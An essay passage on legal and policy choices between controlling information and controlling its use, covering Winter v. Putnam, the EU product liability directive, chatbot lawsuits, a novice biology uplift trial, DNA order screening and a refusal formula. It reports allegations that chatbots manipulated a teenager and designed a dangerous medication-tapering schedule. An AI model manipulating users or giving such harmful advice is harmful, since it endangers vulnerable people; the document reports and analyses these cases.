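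The plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) claimed strict liability, under which a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the company took all possible care. Judge Sneed refused to apply this rule to the contents of a book. He reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. He worried that authors who had to pay for every injury would stop writing about anything risky, and he accepted that we cannot control where words and ideas lead.

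The readers proposed a narrower rule covering only instruction books for dangerous physical activities. Sneed thought nobody could draw that line reliably, because ideas of all kinds come with proposals for action. He didn't want to have to separate "How To Exercise Properly" from "How To Live A Good Life".

Their better argument was that several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. One of those charts omitted the highest land near a landing site. Like the mushroom guide, a chart describes nature for people doing something dangerous. Sneed replied that charts are "highly technical tools". He compared them to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. He added that a compass is defective if it explodes in your hand, but also if it points the wrong way and leads you over a cliff.

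A compass harms people only through what they do with its readings. Likewise, a pilot has to read a chart and steer the aircraft, yet under the chart cases the chart's maker can still be liable. A person's act therefore does not always shield whoever supplied the information.

Sneed's distinction is hard to apply because a pilot who reads the height of a hill from a chart and a cook who matches a mushroom to a description may rely on the page equally heavily, and neither may have another way to check it. His worry about authors is a better reason to treat charts and books differently. A chart maker sells a technical tool for a known purpose and can include the cost of accidents in the chart's price, while strict liability for books could discourage anyone who writes about beekeeping or cutting down trees. But this reason concerns the effects of liability and doesn't show that a wrong sentence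 is less dangerous than a wrong chart.

Sneed also rejected the claim that Putnam had been negligent, because a publisher has no general duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. He left room for exceptions, such as a magazine that had put its own guarantee on a product. He also discussed a California radio station that was held liable for a fatal crash. The station had run a contest in which teenagers raced to find a travelling disc jockey, and two of them caused the crash while speeding after him. Sneed thought a publisher's role was nothing like the station's, which had not only announced where the disc jockey was but also given listeners a reason to drive too fast.

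He suggested in passing that software that fails to produce its intended result might also resemble a compass. A flood-forecasting program that displays 5% when its own data imply 50% fits this description well. A chatbot is harder to classify, because the same program can report the height of the tide and give advice on how to live well.

### Software and information in European law

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which covers defective products, makes a similar distinction in law. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the company's servers, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information does not count as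 a product, so the rules exclude the contents of media files and e-books, as well as source code by itself.

The exclusion of source code shows that the legislators distinguished information from its use. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022), the European Commission's original proposal called source code "pure information" but described software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The same program therefore counts as information when somebody reads it and as a potential cause of damage when a computer runs it.

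This works well for a program that opens flood gates, but it is less clear how it applies to an app that labels a photograph of a deadly mushroom "edible". The app is software and its provider is a manufacturer, but the harm comes from the label. A court could treat the mistake as a defect in how the app classifies photographs, or it could treat the label as information. The first reading seems more natural, since the label exists only because the program ran. Under the second, the exclusion would cover most of the mistakes an information-only machine can make. Even under the first reading, an e-book with the same mistake would remain outside the rules.

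An injured reader of the e-book might still have a claim under national law on contracts or fault, which the directive leaves in place. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It is due to apply from that date, and courts will then have to work out case by case how it treats chatbots.

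### American lawsuits over chatbots

American courts have already begun to consider whether to control information or its use. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that the app manipulated him through characters presented as real people.

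In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed much of the case to go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her holding that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Sneed divided a book into two parts in the same way, with the paper and print in the place of the app's design.

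The company argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbots' output. The amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awarded by courts. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report on the First Amendment site of Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU). But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output.

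*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called this part of the ruling a mistake. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, argued that a model's output expresses its developer's decisions about how to train it. That argument relies on a broad sense of expression, much as Samuel relied on a broad sense of what programmers "put in" to a machine. Developers do make expressive choices, but they don't choose the particular sentence a user reads, and usually could not have predicted it.

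The argument could also hurt developers. Putnam had no duty to check the mushroom guide because it only published what others had written. If a chatbot's words are its developer's own expression, the developer looks more like the guide's writers, whom nobody had sued in that case.

Conway ruled before either side had presented evidence, so she had to take Garcia's allegations as true. The law professor Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway therefore couldn't consider what Google might have done to correct problems its employees had raised in 2021. Lawyers also disagree about how much she settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's side, says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product. Her order answered that question for Garcia's claims, but no jury ever decided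 whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

The parties settled in January 2026. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

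The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible (Fortune, 2026). According to a later AEI article, the company says ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and people he trusted more than 100 times.

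That case has moved more slowly. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy's order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped it with eleven others, over the objection of Adam's father. The order also paused further challenges to the plaintiffs' legal theories until a new judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that on 4 August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. Neither order decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech.

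### Design and content

These cases may depend on whether a court can separate a chatbot's design from what it says. The petition to group the California cases blames ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its human-like manner, its constant availability and its tendency to affirm whatever users feel. A company could shorten the memory or close the app at night without banning any subject, so these look like product features. The tendency to affirm users is harder to classify. It comes from training, which is part of the design, but measuring it requires reading the answers and judging whether the chatbot should have disagreed.

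FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* warns that product claims would make developers block whole subjects. A newspaper can check each sentence before printing it, but a chatbot company can't, so it would have to use blunter methods. People might then lose useful answers about fixing a leak or choosing a cleaning chemical. That would be a serious loss, and Sneed worried about it too. The objection is strongest against strict liability, under which a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. Under a negligence rule, a developer would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, although even a lawsuit that fails is expensive to defend.

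The label "product" may also matter less than those arguing over it assume. In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs won by proving fault, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court had not accepted product liability in that case.

In lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that the law should control how information is used. It told a federal court that chatbots are not liable for "the criminal use of factual information" and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, Mathur-Ashton reported in November (2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

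The position is easiest to defend when a criminal uses the answer to hurt someone, because the police can go after him. It is harder to defend when a user is hurt by following advice. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If they are right, this closely resembles the mushroom case, and there was no wrongdoer using the information for anyone to stop. But unlike the mushroom guide, a chatbot can adapt its advice to one patient, which makes it seem less like a book on general display.

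Unlike a publisher, a chatbot company can watch how people use its answers. Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada raise the question of whether it must. According to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026), OpenAI argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat. Such a duty would control the use of the chatbot's answers rather than the answers themselves, but the company would have to read private conversations and would report some people who were only angry or writing fiction.

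State governments are pressing for changes to the machine. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

### A laboratory trial with novices

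Choosing between controlling information and controlling its use is harder in biology, because a pathogen could harm far more people than one poisoning and can't be recalled once it spreads. How much a refusal protects the public depends on uplift, which is how much better someone performs a dangerous task with a system's help than without it. Refusing to help novices achieves little if they do no better in the laboratory with a chatbot than with a search engine.

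In a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. With groups of nearly equal size, that is about four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

The result is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only nine people finished, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 9 percentage points in the internet group's favour to 6 points in the models' favour, which would mean the models nearly doubled the completion rate.

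Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to compare. They estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Small gains on each task could still add up. Suppose a project has three independent steps and a chatbot multiplies the chance of success at each by the same factor:

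| Effect on each step | Effect on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 0.74 times as likely | 0.4 times as likely |
| 1.4 times as likely | 2.7 times as likely |
| 2.62 times as likely | 18 times as likely |

The trial's completion rates show no sign of such a large gain, but the steps of a real project are not independent, and nine successes are too few to rule out a gain of that size.

The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that written answers don't easily overcome the difficulty of handling living material. About 19 in 20 participants failed, whichever help they had. The laboratory is therefore a useful place for controls, at least against novices. We can learn less from the trial about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might want help with a different part of the work. The models tested are more than a year old, and only another laboratory trial could show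 how much newer ones help.

### Refusing answers and screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This control on materials has some advantages over training a chatbot to refuse. Screeners can examine the sequence being ordered, whereas a chatbot's refusal has to be based on a question that a student might also ask. Screening also works whether the customer planned the order with a textbook, a colleague or a downloaded model whose refusals had been removed.

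Screening orders covers only people who buy from a company that screens. A careful supplier gives little protection if customers can go to a careless one, so the rule has to cover nearly the whole industry. The list of items to screen for can also omit something dangerous. A chatbot can refuse to help before anyone places an order, but only if its developer has made it do so.

People who can't decide between the two could use both. Suppose refusals stop 60 of every 100 people planning an attack, and screening catches 90% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and only four people then get through. But this assumes that a person who obtains answers is no better at getting past the screening. If the answers he obtains cut its success rate to 50%, then 20 get through:

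| Controls | Attackers who get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Refusals only | 40 |
| Screening only, at full strength | 10 |
| Both, working independently | 4 |
| Both, but the remaining answers weaken the screening | 20 |

Strong screening alone works better here than two controls when one undermines the other. This suggests that developers should be strictest about refusing to help people evade safety checks. Such refusals keep the later control working and burden hardly anyone, whereas refusing every question about viruses would burden many students and doctors. People who test screening systems do need help with evasion, but they are few enough for a company to check who they are.

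### When each control works better

The earlier rule for when a model should refuse can take account of later guards. The benefit of answering an honest user is still 1, and $q$ is still the chance that the user is an attacker. Let $L$ be the harm an attacker would do with the answer if nobody stopped him, and let $g$ be the share of attackers whom later guards stop. The model should refuse when

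$$q > \frac{1}{1 + L(1-g)}$$

| Harm from an unstopped attack | Share that guards stop | Refuse if attackers exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 in 101 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000,000 | None | About 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | About 1 in 10,000 |

Good guards make it reasonable to answer nearly everyone when the possible harm is modest. Controlling use therefore suits phishing, because a company can usually recover from an email that gets past its filters. When the possible harm is a million times the benefit of answering, there is a strong reason to refuse even slightly suspicious requests, even if the guards stop 99 attackers in 100. The share $g$ is also uncertain for a disaster that has never happened, because nobody has seen how well the guards work against one.

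The formula leaves out marginal risk, so it overstates the value of refusing an attacker who can find the answer in a library. If the answer isn't available elsewhere, a developer should be most cautious about steps it can't reverse. It can refuse a type of question at first and allow it later if evidence suggests the answers are safe, but it can't impose refusals after publishing the model's weights.

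Advice on medication calls for a different remedy. A patient who wants to take fewer pills needs no supplier, tools or accomplice, so there may be no later point at which anyone could stop her, which favours controlling the chatbot's answer. But a refusal might lead her to stop the pills abruptly, which could be worse than reducing the dose on a cautious schedule. The developer could have the chatbot explain the danger and refer her to the doctor who prescribed the pills, then measure what patients do afterwards.

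The city could similarly let registered repair crews read its map in the harbour office, record who opened it, and give the insurer only an overall rating. A saboteur might still bribe an engineer, so the city would also need the harbour patrol, but the patrol would have far fewer people to worry about.
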